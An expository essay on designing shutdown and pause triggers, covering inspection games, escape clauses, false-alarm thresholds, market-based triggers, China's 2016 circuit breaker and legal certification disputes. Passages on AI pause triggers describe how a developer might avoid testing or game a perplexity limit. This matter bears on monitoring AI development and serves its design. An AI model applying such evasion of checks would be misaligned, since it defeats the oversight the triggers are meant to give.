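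If the inspector commits to this schedule, the operator behaves legally until the inspector has used the visit. Von Stengel shows that this commitment raises the inspector's payoff when a detected violation harms both sides. But after the visit, nothing restrains the operator for the rest of the period. A monitoring programme has the same weakness if it spends its whole budget before the danger has passed and the operator can see that it has done so.

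In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing inspection procedures in advance leads the operator to act legally even when inspections can produce false alarms.

Waiting is sometimes better than committing first. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, study enforcement that can both punish a violation and repair the harm. An enforcer who waits can match its effort to the violation that has occurred, and the ability to do so may be worth more than the deterrence from committing first. This flexibility has little value when the harm is irreversible, as it would be in many of the cases for which people propose shutdown triggers.

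### A limit with an escape clause

In inspection games, everyone knows what the operator ought to do. Often, though, the successor knows more about this than the drafter but is also biased. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (working paper 2016, journal version 2020), Halac and Yared ask how to use the successor's knowledge without giving in to the bias.

In a standard example, a head office lets a division manager choose how much to invest. The manager knows how much the project needs and always wants to spend more than that. The head office cannot pay bonuses or impose fines. It can only decide which amounts to permit and whether to pay for an audit, which reveals the true need.

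*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, 2006) analyses the case where audits are impossible. The biased successor is a person's own later self, who will know how urgent the expenses are but will be tempted to save too little. Under fairly weak assumptions about how needs vary, the best rule lets the later self spend freely up to a limit.

Suppose the need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150, and the manager wants to spend 10 more than the need. Each side's loss is half the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount it would choose. The best limit is then 140. A manager with a need of 100 spends 110, and every manager with a need of 130 or more spends 140. Those who reach the limit have an average need of 140, so the limit matches their needs on average. A limit of 130 would bind managers whose needs average 135,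 so they would get too little on average.

Under the same assumptions, banning a range of amounts below the limit would make things worse. Some managers would drop to the bottom of the banned range, but others would jump to the top, and their extra spending would outweigh any benefit.

If a rare emergency raises the need to 200, a limit of 140 leaves the project 60 short, for a loss of 60²/2 = 1,800. An audit that costs head office 200, in the same units as the losses, is then clearly worthwhile. More generally, an audit is worthwhile when the need is above 160, because the shortfall then exceeds 20 and the loss exceeds 20²/2 = 200. Head office can therefore let the manager either spend up to 140 freely or ask for an audit. If the audit shows a need above 160, the manager receives exactly that amount. Otherwise, head office punishes the request, for instance with a smaller budget. In an emergency,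 the manager is willing to ask for an audit because the manager wants 210, and 200 is much closer to that than 140.

Halac and Yared call this rule a threshold with an escape clause. They prove that it is the best possible rule when audits are cheap enough and worth using. The main alternative is to audit a middle range of needs but not the highest ones. Managers in the middle would then avoid the audit by claiming to have the highest needs. To deter this, head office has to set spending at the top higher than managers in the middle would want, so some managers with higher needs overspend. The loss from this overspending does not shrink as audits become cheaper, so below a certain audit cost head office does better to audit the top as well.

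Even when audits are very cheap, head office should not audit every manager. It can offer, without an audit, just enough money for the smallest project. Managers whose needs are close to that amount will take it, which saves the cost of auditing them.

When audits are more expensive, auditing only claims in the middle range can be best. This stops managers with low needs from claiming slightly higher ones and saves the cost of auditing the highest claims. (If audits are more expensive still, head office drops them and returns to a simple limit.) But auditing the middle range requires head office to keep promises it will later regret. It has to give some audited managers more than their verified need, because they would otherwise avoid the audit, and it has to punish others for asking, even though by then both sides would prefer to set the right budget.

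A head office that cannot keep such promises gives every audited manager exactly what the audit supports. Halac and Yared show that in that case a threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worth its cost. The result requires one further assumption about preferences, which the standard examples satisfy. This may help explain why such rules are common. Since 2010, for example, Germany's fiscal rule has let the government exceed its deficit limit after natural disasters or in unusual emergencies, with parliament's approval and a plan to reduce the extra debt.

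Head office still wastes money on audits if it cannot punish unnecessary requests. In the example, a manager with a need of 145 would ask for an audit, because a budget of 145 is better than one of 140. Head office would spend 200 to avoid a loss of 12.5. If the limit stays at 140, unnecessary audits like this happen in one ordinary year out of ten. Head office would then want to lower the limit, since the managers with the highest ordinary needs no longer use it, and that would lead still more managers to ask. Charging the manager for the audit solves the problem in this example, because a manager who pays the full 200 asks only if the need exceeds about 152, which never happens in an ordinary year.

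A successor who wants to continue a profitable activity however dangerous it becomes has what Halac and Yared call an extreme bias. Letting such a successor choose within a range is useless because they will always choose the top. The best rule is a single fixed ceiling with an escape clause, if auditing is worthwhile. For a pause trigger, this suggests that a developer should have to stop at a fixed point until it proves, at its own expense, that going further is safe.

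All this assumes that an audit can settle the facts. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, consider a regulator that cannot verify a company's costs and can write only a few standard contracts. Without verification, an escape clause is a right to renegotiate, and a company that invokes it cancels its contract and receives a new offer. The clause can still be worth having because the new contract can suit the company better. But companies sometimes understate high costs, since an honest report would let the regulator negotiate tougher terms.

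### When the regulator cannot commit

Ahmadzadeh examines how much commitment an overseer needs. In his model, a regulator sets pollution standards for firms that know their own costs of cutting emissions and can leave the country if a standard is too strict. The regulator can pay to inspect a firm's costs but cannot commit to the standard it will set after an inspection. If inspections follow fixed rules, the best policy is to set a common standard for firms that can cut emissions cheaply, without inspecting them. The regulator inspects firms with intermediate costs and sets each one the strictest standard that firm will accept. Firms with very high costs get a standard they refuse, and they leave.

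If inspections are cheap, the regulator can do as well as under this policy by committing only to inspect any firm that asks, which is a much less demanding commitment than a schedule of random checks. This works because the regulator learns something useful from the inspection, namely how strict a standard the firm can bear, whereas an inspector learns nothing new by checking an operator who is certain to comply. A right to inspection on request helps with escape clauses, because a developer that wants an exemption will ask to be inspected. It cannot replace unrequested checks, because a developer that is hiding a danger will not ask.

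### How checking should change over time

Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, ask how often to check someone who reports repeatedly. In their example, a chief executive is looking for a company to buy. Each period brings one candidate, good or bad, and only the chief executive knows which. The board wants a good purchase, but the chief executive just wants a deal. The board can pay to verify any claim that a candidate is good, and it can refuse all future deals if it catches a lie.

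When checking costs little and there is plenty of time, the board does best to check the chief executive's claims at random, and less and less often, until a deadline at which it accepts any candidate deal. Checks can become rarer because a chief executive caught lying loses the chance of a later deal, and that chance becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches.

Suppose that one candidate in five is good, that a deal is worth 1 to the chief executive, and that each period of delay reduces its value by 10 per cent. One period before the deadline, admitting that a candidate is bad is worth 0.9, because a deal is certain in the next period. Lying is worth 1 if the board doesn't check and 0 if it does, so a 10 per cent chance of a check is enough to deter lying. One period earlier, admitting that a candidate is bad is worth only 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.83, so the board has to check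 17 per cent of the time. In the two periods before that, working backwards, it has to check about 22 and 26 per cent of the time.

Copying this pattern of declining checks into a safety instruction would be risky. Li and Libgober find that when time is short and a bad project is worse than none, checks may instead become more frequent and reach certainty in the last period, because the chief executive has less and less to lose from being caught. A developer with a dangerous model and a launch date is closer to this case. With a long horizon, checks decline even when a bad project is worse than none, but only because the board will probably have found a good one before the deadline forces it to accept anything.

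The pattern also changes when verification is expensive. The board then starts without any checks, rejects at random some candidates the chief executive calls good, and begins to verify only later. The random rejections discourage lying because a rejection ends the search. The decline in checking depends less on the board's ability to keep its word. In versions where the board can renegotiate, or can commit only within each period, admitting that a candidate is bad still improves the chief executive's later prospects, which reduces the need for checks.

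### Successors who prefer not to know

The successor is often the only one who can check for a danger, and an instruction that applies only when the successor knows of the danger gives it a reason not to check. Suppose the successor gains 10 by continuing and, if the danger is present, bears 4 of a total harm of 30. The danger has a 10 per cent chance of being present, a test reduces the successor's payoff by 1, and the successor will obey the instruction to stop if the test finds the danger. Without the test, the successor continues and expects 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6. With it, the successor continues nine times out of ten and expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Society's expected payoff is 7 without the test and 8 with it. Testing therefore makes society 1 better off but the successor 1.6 worse off.

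Even if the test were free, the successor would do better not to run it, expecting 9 with the test and 9.6 without it. The successor gains p(G − B) + k by not testing, where p is the probability of danger, G the gain from continuing, B the successor's share of the harm and k the cost of the test. This advantage grows with what the successor gives up by obeying, so a stricter instruction gives it a stronger reason not to test. An AI developer that writes and applies its own thresholds, as Anthropic does, has a similar incentive not to declare one crossed.

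People avoid finding out even when very little is at stake. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked participants to choose between receiving 6 dollars and 5 dollars. When participants could see that taking 6 would leave a stranger with 1 dollar instead of 5, about three-quarters gave up the extra dollar. In another version, they had to click a button to find out how their choice would affect the stranger, and 44 per cent did not click, although clicking was free.

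The law partly addresses people who avoid finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to look for relevant patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence were not enough, so a successor who never pays for a test might escape the rule.

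A drafter can do better by making the trigger fire by default when there is no recent test result. A successor who does not test then has to stop and gets nothing, while one who tests has an expected payoff of 8. The successor will therefore test, but will prefer the test least likely to find anything.

### Commitments that others must pay to see

Committing to monitoring in advance deters an operator only if the operator knows about the commitment. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that moving first may lose all its value if others see the first move even slightly imperfectly. The following payoffs, similar to those he used, show why. The overseer chooses strict or lax monitoring, the operator chooses to be careful or reckless, and the overseer's payoff is listed first.

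| | Operator is careful | Operator is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monitoring | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Lax monitoring | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

An operator that can see the overseer's choice is careful under strict monitoring and reckless under lax monitoring, so the overseer chooses strict monitoring and gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4. Now suppose the operator has a small chance of misreading the choice. If it is certain that the monitoring is strict, it will treat any sign of laxity as a mistake and remain careful. The overseer can then relax the monitoring and get 6, so the operator was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is lax monitoring and a reckless operator, which gives the overseer 4, the same as if it could not commit.

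Felix Várdy's *The Value of Commitment in Stackelberg Games with Observation Costs* (2004) reaches a similar result for an operator that can observe the overseer's choice perfectly, but only at a cost. An operator that is sure of what it would find will not look, however small the cost, so the overseer can again relax the monitoring unseen.

Commitment keeps its value if both sides randomise. Suppose looking costs the operator 0.1. In one equilibrium, the overseer monitors strictly 90 per cent of the time, and the operator looks half the time and is careful whenever it does not look. Looking lets the operator gain 1 by being reckless when monitoring is lax, which happens 10 per cent of the time, so the expected gain equals the cost. The overseer gets 5 from strict monitoring. From lax monitoring it gets 4 if the operator looks and 6 if it does not, which also averages 5. The overseer therefore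 does as well as if everyone could see its choice at no cost. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens had shown in 1997 that Bagwell's noisy games also have an equilibrium of this kind, in which the overseer does almost as well as with perfect observation when errors are rare.

In this example the good equilibrium disappears once looking costs more than 0.5. John Morgan and Várdy tested the idea in a laboratory in 2004. First movers kept most of the advantage of commitment when the cost of looking was low and lost it when the cost was high, although participants did not randomise as the theory predicts. An overseer who has paid for strict monitoring therefore has good reason to spend a little more on making that monitoring easy to see, for example by publishing its inspection budget and the number of checks it has done.

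## Where should the threshold be set when the measurement is unreliable?

Real tests of a dam, a bank or an AI model are sometimes wrong, unlike the audits in Townsend's model, which always reveal a firm's true return. The drafter must therefore also decide how alarming a result has to be before the successor acts on it.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Let F be the loss from a false trigger and M the loss from a missed one, each compared with what the right decision would have achieved. If p is the probability of danger given everything known so far, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and not acting has one of pM. Acting is therefore better when

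pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. It depends only on the ratio between the two losses. A successor who waits until the probability of danger exceeds 50 per cent is treating the two errors as equally bad.

Suppose that 2 per cent of cases are dangerous. That is below the 5 per cent threshold, so without further evidence the successor should carry on. Suppose also that a test detects 90 per cent of dangerous cases but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the test raises the alarm in 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. The probability of danger after an alarm is therefore 18 in 116, or about 15.5 per cent. That is above the threshold, so the successor should stop, even though about five in six alarms are false.

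Following the test in this way loses 0.136 per case on average, of which 0.098 comes from false triggers and 0.038 from missed ones. Never stopping loses 0.38, and always stopping loses 0.98.

Many instruments give a reading on a scale, so the drafter has to choose a cut-off. By Bayes' rule, the trigger should fire when the reading is more than (F/M) × (1 − q)/q times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one, where q is the probability of danger before the test. In the example, that threshold is 49/19, or about 2.6, and the alarm is nine times as likely in a dangerous case, so the trigger should fire. But someone who put the initial probability at 0.2 per cent would require a ratio of about 26 and dismiss the same alarm. Because people who disagree about how likely the danger is will also disagree about how to act on the evidence, there is good reason to settle the cut-off before any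 evidence arrives.

### Successors who stop believing the alarm

A trigger whose alarms are usually false is hard to keep obeying, even when obeying it is right. In the example, there is a 43 per cent chance that the first five alarms are all false and a 19 per cent chance that the first ten are. A successor who has stopped work for ten false alarms in a row may reasonably suspect that the test is worse than its makers claimed, since it is hard to tell a bad test from a run of bad luck.

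The successor's own losses also differ from society's. If the successor bears the full loss of 1 from an unnecessary stop but only 4 of the 19 from a missed danger, its private threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. It will then ignore an alarm that indicates a 15.5 per cent chance of danger, even if it accepts all the figures, and it can cite past false alarms as a respectable excuse. If the drafter promises to compensate it for half its loss from each false stop, its private threshold falls to 0.5/4.5, or about 11 per cent, and it will obey the alarm. Stating beforehand how many false alarms to expect, in this case about ten in every hundred checks, also helps keep the first few from discrediting the test.

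### Looking more than once

A test that someone repeats every month has more chances to be wrong. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they have to decide whether to stop a trial while patients are still joining it. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are in fact equally good. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 what happens if researchers apply that test repeatedly as the data accumulate and stop at the first positive result. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. (Five separate sets of data would give 23 per cent, but each look here includes the data from the earlier ones.)

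Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a correction in 1979 that requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. With five looks, the difference between the treatments must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. The overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent, and the last look is almost as sensitive as a single test, which would require 1.96.

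The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used these boundaries. It gave 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack either the drug propranolol or a placebo, and its monitoring board planned to review the deaths seven times. At several early reviews, the difference in deaths between the groups exceeded 1.96 standard errors but did not reach the boundary. At the sixth review, in October 1981, the difference was 2.82 standard errors, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped nine months early. In the final count, 7.2 per cent of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8 per cent of the placebo group.

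An independent monitoring board, which sees a trial's results while the researchers usually do not, treats the stopping boundary as a guideline. If the results cross it, the board may still recommend continuing, for instance because the follow-up is too short to show side effects. The board may also recommend stopping a trial that hasn't crossed the boundary because patients are being harmed or another trial has settled the question. In most trials the sponsor makes the final decision.

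A drafter should be careful about copying these boundaries into a safety instruction, because they guard against false triggers by making it very difficult to stop early. When a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false one, the instruction should guard mainly against missed triggers. Trial boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. A successor who applies the F/(F + M) rule directly does not need to correct for the number of looks, because each new probability already takes all the data into account. But this works only if the initial probability was set honestly, and a successor who wants to continue has an incentive to set it low.

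### Triggers that change what they measure

A share price, unlike a thermometer reading, depends on what the person reading it plans to do, because traders care about what will happen to the company. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) examines what happens when someone uses a price to decide whether to intervene.

Their main example is a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth 60 with a bad chief executive, 80 with a mediocre one and 100 with a good one. Replacing a bad one raises the value by 20, and replacing any other isn't worthwhile. The traders know which kind the company has, but the board sees only the share price. If traders expect the board to replace a bad chief executive, they price the company at 80, the same as one with a mediocre chief executive. Suppose also that bad chief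 executives are rare enough that a board seeing a price of 80 prefers to do nothing. The company with the bad one is then worth only 60. But if the price were 60, the board would infer that its chief executive was bad and replace them, making the company worth 80, so no price is consistent with the board's response to it.

The board can solve this problem if its own information lets it tell a bad chief executive from a mediocre one, even roughly, because it can then interpret a price of 80 correctly. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices complement a decision-maker's own information but cannot replace it. When that information is only moderately good, there are also equilibria in which the decision-maker steps in too often or too rarely. They also suggest watching several of the firm's securities at once, or opening a market in a security that pays out if the decision-maker acts.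 The problem does not arise when stepping in lowers the price. For example, when a bank supervisor sells a bank's assets cheaply to protect depositors, a worse bank always has a lower price.

Fixing the response in advance does not remove the circularity, as proposals for contingent capital show. Contingent capital is bank debt that converts into shares when the bank weakens, which rebuilds its capital without a bailout. Some economists proposed using the bank's own share price as the trigger. *Contingent Capital* (Prescott 2011) gives simple examples of what can go wrong, restated here in dollars. A bank has 100 shares and owes $100, and the debt converts if the share price falls to $1.50 or below.

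| | Creditors receive 100 shares; bank worth $280 | Creditors receive 50 shares; bank worth $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price if traders expect no conversion | $1.80, so no conversion | $1.40, so the debt must convert |
| Share price if traders expect conversion | $1.40, so the debt converts | $1.60, so the debt must not convert |
| Result | Either expectation comes true | Neither expectation can come true |

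In the first case, the same bank may or may not convert its debt, depending on what traders believe. In the second, there is no stable price. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that a single equilibrium requires a conversion that transfers no value between shareholders and creditors. Here the creditors would have to receive about 67 shares, which at the trigger price are worth the $100 they are owed. Many supporters had wanted conversion to punish managers for taking too much risk, but a conversion on these terms could not do so.

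*On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2019) identifies an error that invalidates the theorem behind this claim. In its model, a single equilibrium can exist when conversion penalises shareholders. Continuous trading lets the share price adjust as it approaches the trigger, which removes many of the extra equilibria. This result does not extend to contracts where conversion would make shareholders richer.

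Traders in a laboratory also did not reliably find the right price. Prescott reports experiments he ran with Douglas Davis and Oleg Korenok, in which people traded an asset whose value changed if its price crossed a trigger. The trigger often fired when the asset's underlying value did not warrant it, and for some ranges of value these errors occurred more than half the time. When conversion hurt shareholders, the errors were concentrated at values just above the trigger, where a drafter might tolerate them.

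### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading if prices move too far. People who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China announced a circuit breaker in December 2015, after the CSI 300 index of large mainland companies had lost 45 per cent of its value in three months that summer. A move of 5 per cent from the previous day's close would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent would end it for the day. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the new rule, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 1:12 pm. After the halt, the fall reached 7 per cent by 1:33. On 7 January, the index hit the first threshold at 9:42 am and the second at 9:58, after about a minute of further trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.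 According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, the regulator said that the breaker had amplified volatility.

The regulator's verdict does not prove that traders rushed to sell, but *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, found patterns consistent with a rush in stock index futures. Prices jumped suddenly in 10 of the 624 minutes studied under the breaker (1.60 per cent), compared with 13 of 2,700 minutes in the ten trading days before it (0.48 per cent). Jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5 per cent threshold. This pattern did not appear in a comparison period when the index also moved sharply but there was no breaker. Trading in the main contract rose from 52 to 81 contracts a minute, while the supply of waiting orders hardly changed.

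But two other signs of a rush were missing. As the market neared the threshold, prices were no more likely to fall from one minute to the next, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Ten jumps in four days is also a small sample. Jian and colleagues excluded all trading after the 5 per cent halts because the halts could have biased the results, so their findings do not cover the fall from 5 to 7 per cent, which looks most like panic.

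Investors had another reason to sell. A ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a company was about to expire, and some analysts predicted that over 1 trillion yuan of shares would reach the market, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Jian and colleagues describe the four days as free of major news, but an investor who expected those sales had good reason to sell before then, whether or not the market had a circuit breaker.

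Halts can also do damage after they begin. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao found that the halts of 4 and 7 January made prices slower to adjust to new information and contributed to volatility.

American evidence on the magnet effect is divided too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears a halt, along with market data that support it. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the four American halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. The federation represents the exchanges that operate such halts, so it has an interest in the result, but its finding is based on real halts, which are rare.

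The case against China's thresholds is stronger than the case against circuit breakers in general. BOFIT notes that the breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, so it was bound to trigger often even if nobody rushed to sell. Investors quoted in Gulf Times' *China circuit breaker slammed for stoking volatility* also complained that the two thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day. The American thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 per cent, according to the SEC, the country's securities regulator. None of the four American halts in March 2020 led to a second one on the same day.

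### One threshold or several

Stages work better when the first one provides new information. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an alarm leads only to a short halt and a second test of the same quality. If the second test also raises the alarm, the probability of danger rises from 15.5 to 62 per cent, and the successor stops for good. If it doesn't, the probability falls back to 2 per cent and work resumes.

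Requiring two alarms cuts false triggers from 98 to about 10 per 1,000 cases but raises missed dangers from 2 to almost 4. The expected loss falls from 0.136 to 0.082 per case, so the second test is worth having if each use, including the short halt, adds a loss of less than about 0.47. A successor will also find it easier to respect a trigger that is right more often than not. But the calculation assumes that the two tests err independently. If the same flaw can cause both to err, the second test adds little besides delay.

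China's 15-minute halt gave traders time to think but no new evidence about what shares were worth. Traders could also tell that the longer halt was close, which gave them a reason to sell quickly. An operator has a similar reason to hurry if it can do its most dangerous work between the first warning and the final stop, so the first stage should restrict that work as well as start a timer.

### Early or late warnings

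Leading indicators, such as cracks in a dam, change before the harm begins, while lagging indicators, such as flooding in the valley below, change afterward. Lagging indicators tend to be more accurate, but by the time they change, acting may prevent only part of the harm.

The original test gives warning in time to prevent all the harm, but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases. A later test might detect just as many dangers and raise a false alarm in only 1 per cent. If half the harm has happened by the time the later test fires, its average loss is about 0.22 per case, against 0.136 for the original. The later test is better only if less than about a quarter of the harm has happened by then. Bank capital ratios, which regulators often use as triggers, tend to lag a bank's true condition.

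A drafter who wants an early warning must therefore accept false alarms and find a way to keep the successor's trust despite them. Leading indicators may also miss a new kind of danger, since they predict harm only through links that held in the past, and the calculation leaves out this risk.

### Precise or vague wording

Lawyers call a speed limit of 60 a rule and an order to drive at a safe speed a standard. The rule is easy to check, but it allows 60 on ice. The standard covers ice, fog and dangers that nobody has thought of, but the driver and the police officer may disagree about what it requires. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often. A shutdown trigger may fire once or never, so this reasoning favours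 a standard.

The successor's bias is a reason to prefer a numerical rule, because someone who wants to continue can nearly always argue that a danger is not yet "serious" but has less room to argue about a number. However, people respond to numerical limits by manipulating what is measured. Sundaresan and Wang's *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (2010), an earlier version of their paper, gives the example of Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Lehman used transactions known as Repo 105 to take assets off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of each quarter, when it had to report. Developers could get around a limit on an AI model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, in a similar way if they could choose the text.

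If every operator can understate its reading by two points, the drafter can set the limit two points lower. Usually only some can, and a lower limit then stops honest operators too early without catching the most skilful manipulators. Measuring at random times helps against tricks like Lehman's, which depend on knowing the reporting date.

Leaving the decision to an official's judgement makes this kind of manipulation harder, but officials hesitate. Sundaresan and Wang cite political pressure and the fear of raising a false alarm as reasons. An official who will be blamed for a mistaken halt has a private threshold above F/(F + M), as the successor does.

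Drafters can combine a numerical threshold with an official's judgement. Notes that Credit Suisse issued in February 2011 would convert into shares if a capital ratio fell to 7 per cent or if the Swiss regulator decided that they should. The Squam Lake Group, a circle of American financial economists, proposed instead that conversion should require both a bad accounting number and an official declaration of a systemic crisis. If either condition is enough, the regulator can still act when a bank manipulates its ratio, so fewer dangers are missed, but an error in either condition can cause a false trigger. Requiring both makes false triggers rarer, but a manipulated number or a timid official can then prevent conversion when it is needed. When a missed trigger would be far worse than a false one, it is usually safer to let either condition suffice.

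## Who decides that the condition has been met?

Even a carefully worded trigger has no effect until someone with the necessary authority finds that the condition has been met. If the successor then has no choice about what to do, whoever made the finding has in effect made the decision. People who want to hasten, delay or prevent the action will therefore argue about the finding, or about who was entitled to make it.

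### Laws that wait for a fact

In 1810, Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing neutral American ships. Congress reopened trade with the two countries, but provided that if one withdrew its edicts against neutral shipping and the other did not follow within three months, an earlier trade ban would again apply to the other. The President was to declare by proclamation when a country had withdrawn its edicts.

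That August, Napoleon's foreign minister wrote that France had revoked its decrees, subject to conditions. President James Madison accepted this claim and issued the proclamation in November. French seizures continued, but the ban revived against Britain in February 1811, and American officials seized the cargo of a ship from Liverpool. The owners argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could revive a law conditionally as well as outright. The Court enforced the ban without addressing in its brief opinion whether Napoleon had met the condition, which he probably had not.

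*Field v. Clark* (1892) set out the reasoning more fully. The Tariff Act of 1890 admitted sugar, coffee, tea and hides duty-free. If a country that produced them taxed American goods at rates the President considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for as long as he thought just, and duties already fixed by Congress would apply. According to LexPlug's *Field v. Clark*, the majority held that the President was only acting as Congress's agent to determine a fact, not legislating. Justice Lucius Lamar objected that deciding what is unreasonable, and how long to suspend the exemption, is an exercise of legislative discretion.

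Lamar described the President's task more accurately than the majority did. Anyone can look up a foreign duty on flour, but deciding whether the duty is unreasonable requires a policy judgment. The majority was more convincing about the action that followed, since Congress had chosen the goods and the rates. A vague trigger leaves much of the decision to the certifier, even when the drafter has specified every detail of the action.

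The importers in *Field* also disputed the certification of the Act itself. PastPaperHero's *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark, 143 U.S. 649 (1892)* recounts their allegation that the bill the presiding officers and the President had signed differed from the versions in the congressional journals. The Court refused to compare the texts and treated the officers' signatures as conclusive. That rule makes it certain what the law is, but nobody can correct the officers if they sign the wrong text.

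Presidential findings have similar protection. In *United States v. George S. Bush & Co.* (1940), a dispute about duties on canned clams from Japan, the Court held that when Congress makes an action depend on an officer's judgement that certain facts exist, courts may not review that judgement. But in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Court struck down a power to ban certain oil shipments because Congress had set no standard and required no finding. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it ruled that Congress could not give the job of certifying to an official whom Congress could dismiss.

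### North Dakota's premature certificate

Thirteen American states had laws ready to ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which it did in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022. North Dakota's ban would begin 30 days after the state attorney general certified that the Court had issued a judgment restoring the states' power to prohibit abortion. Attorney General Drew Wrigley sent his certificate on 28 June, so the ban was due to start on 28 July.

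The Court issues its judgment separately, though, at least 25 days after its opinion, to give the losing side time to ask for a rehearing. In a complaint hosted by the Brennan Center (2022), lawyers for the state's only abortion clinic called Wrigley's certificate premature because the Court had not yet issued its judgment. Judge Bruce Romanick agreed on 27 July. The Hill's *Judge blocks North Dakota's trigger abortion ban* reports that he did so because the Court could still change its decision during the rehearing period, although it almost never does. The earliest valid date for a certificate was 26 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota's Abortion Ban Declaration Premature, Court Says* (2022).

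Wrigley immediately started another 30-day countdown after the ruling (Kolpack, Associated Press, *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion*, 2022). The delay gave the clinic time to move to Moorhead, Minnesota, without a gap in services (MPR News, *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion*, 2022). In August, Romanick blocked the ban again, this time in the dispute over whether it violated the state constitution. In October, the state's Supreme Court told him to weigh the clinic's chances of winning, and he kept the block in place (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley*).

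Nobody doubted that *Roe* had been overturned. The first challenge succeeded because the legislature had chosen a formal event with an exact date, which a judge could easily verify. It gave the clinic only one more month because the attorney general could correct the error at once. The constitutional challenge was to the ban itself and delayed it for much longer.

Other states handled certification differently. Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota named no certifier, and their bans took effect as soon as the Court ruled, although judges soon suspended some of them. Texas, Idaho and Tennessee also named no certifier, but their bans took effect 30 days after the judgment, on 25 August. Missouri allowed any one of the attorney general, the governor or the legislature to certify, and the attorney general did so on the day of the opinion. Utah gave the task to the legislature's lawyer, who certified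 that evening. In Wyoming the attorney general reported to the governor, who certified four weeks after the opinion.

Mississippi's attorney general had a harder question because part of it required a forecast. She had to determine both that the Court had overruled *Roe* and that it would probably uphold the state's ban, and she did so within three days. Most of these officials supported the bans they brought into force, but that hardly affected the accuracy of their findings here, because anyone could read the Supreme Court's opinion.

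### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

In July 2015, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The resolution ended earlier sanctions but provided for their return if Iran broke the agreement. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions, so the drafters made their return the default. Any "JCPOA participant State" could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off.

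A permanent member of the Security Council that wanted the sanctions on Iran back could veto the resolution that would have kept them lifted. A participant without a veto, such as Germany, needed seven of the fifteen members to withhold their votes, since a resolution requires nine. UN inspectors supplied much of the evidence about Iran's programme, but a participant could start the process of restoring sanctions by stating that it believed there had been a breach, without an inspector's confirmation.

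The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. In August 2020, after the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo still sent a notification. He argued that the resolution listed the United States as a participant and that nothing in it removed that status. Thirteen of the other fourteen members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the agreement. Indonesia's ambassador, then the Council's president, said he was in no position to act.

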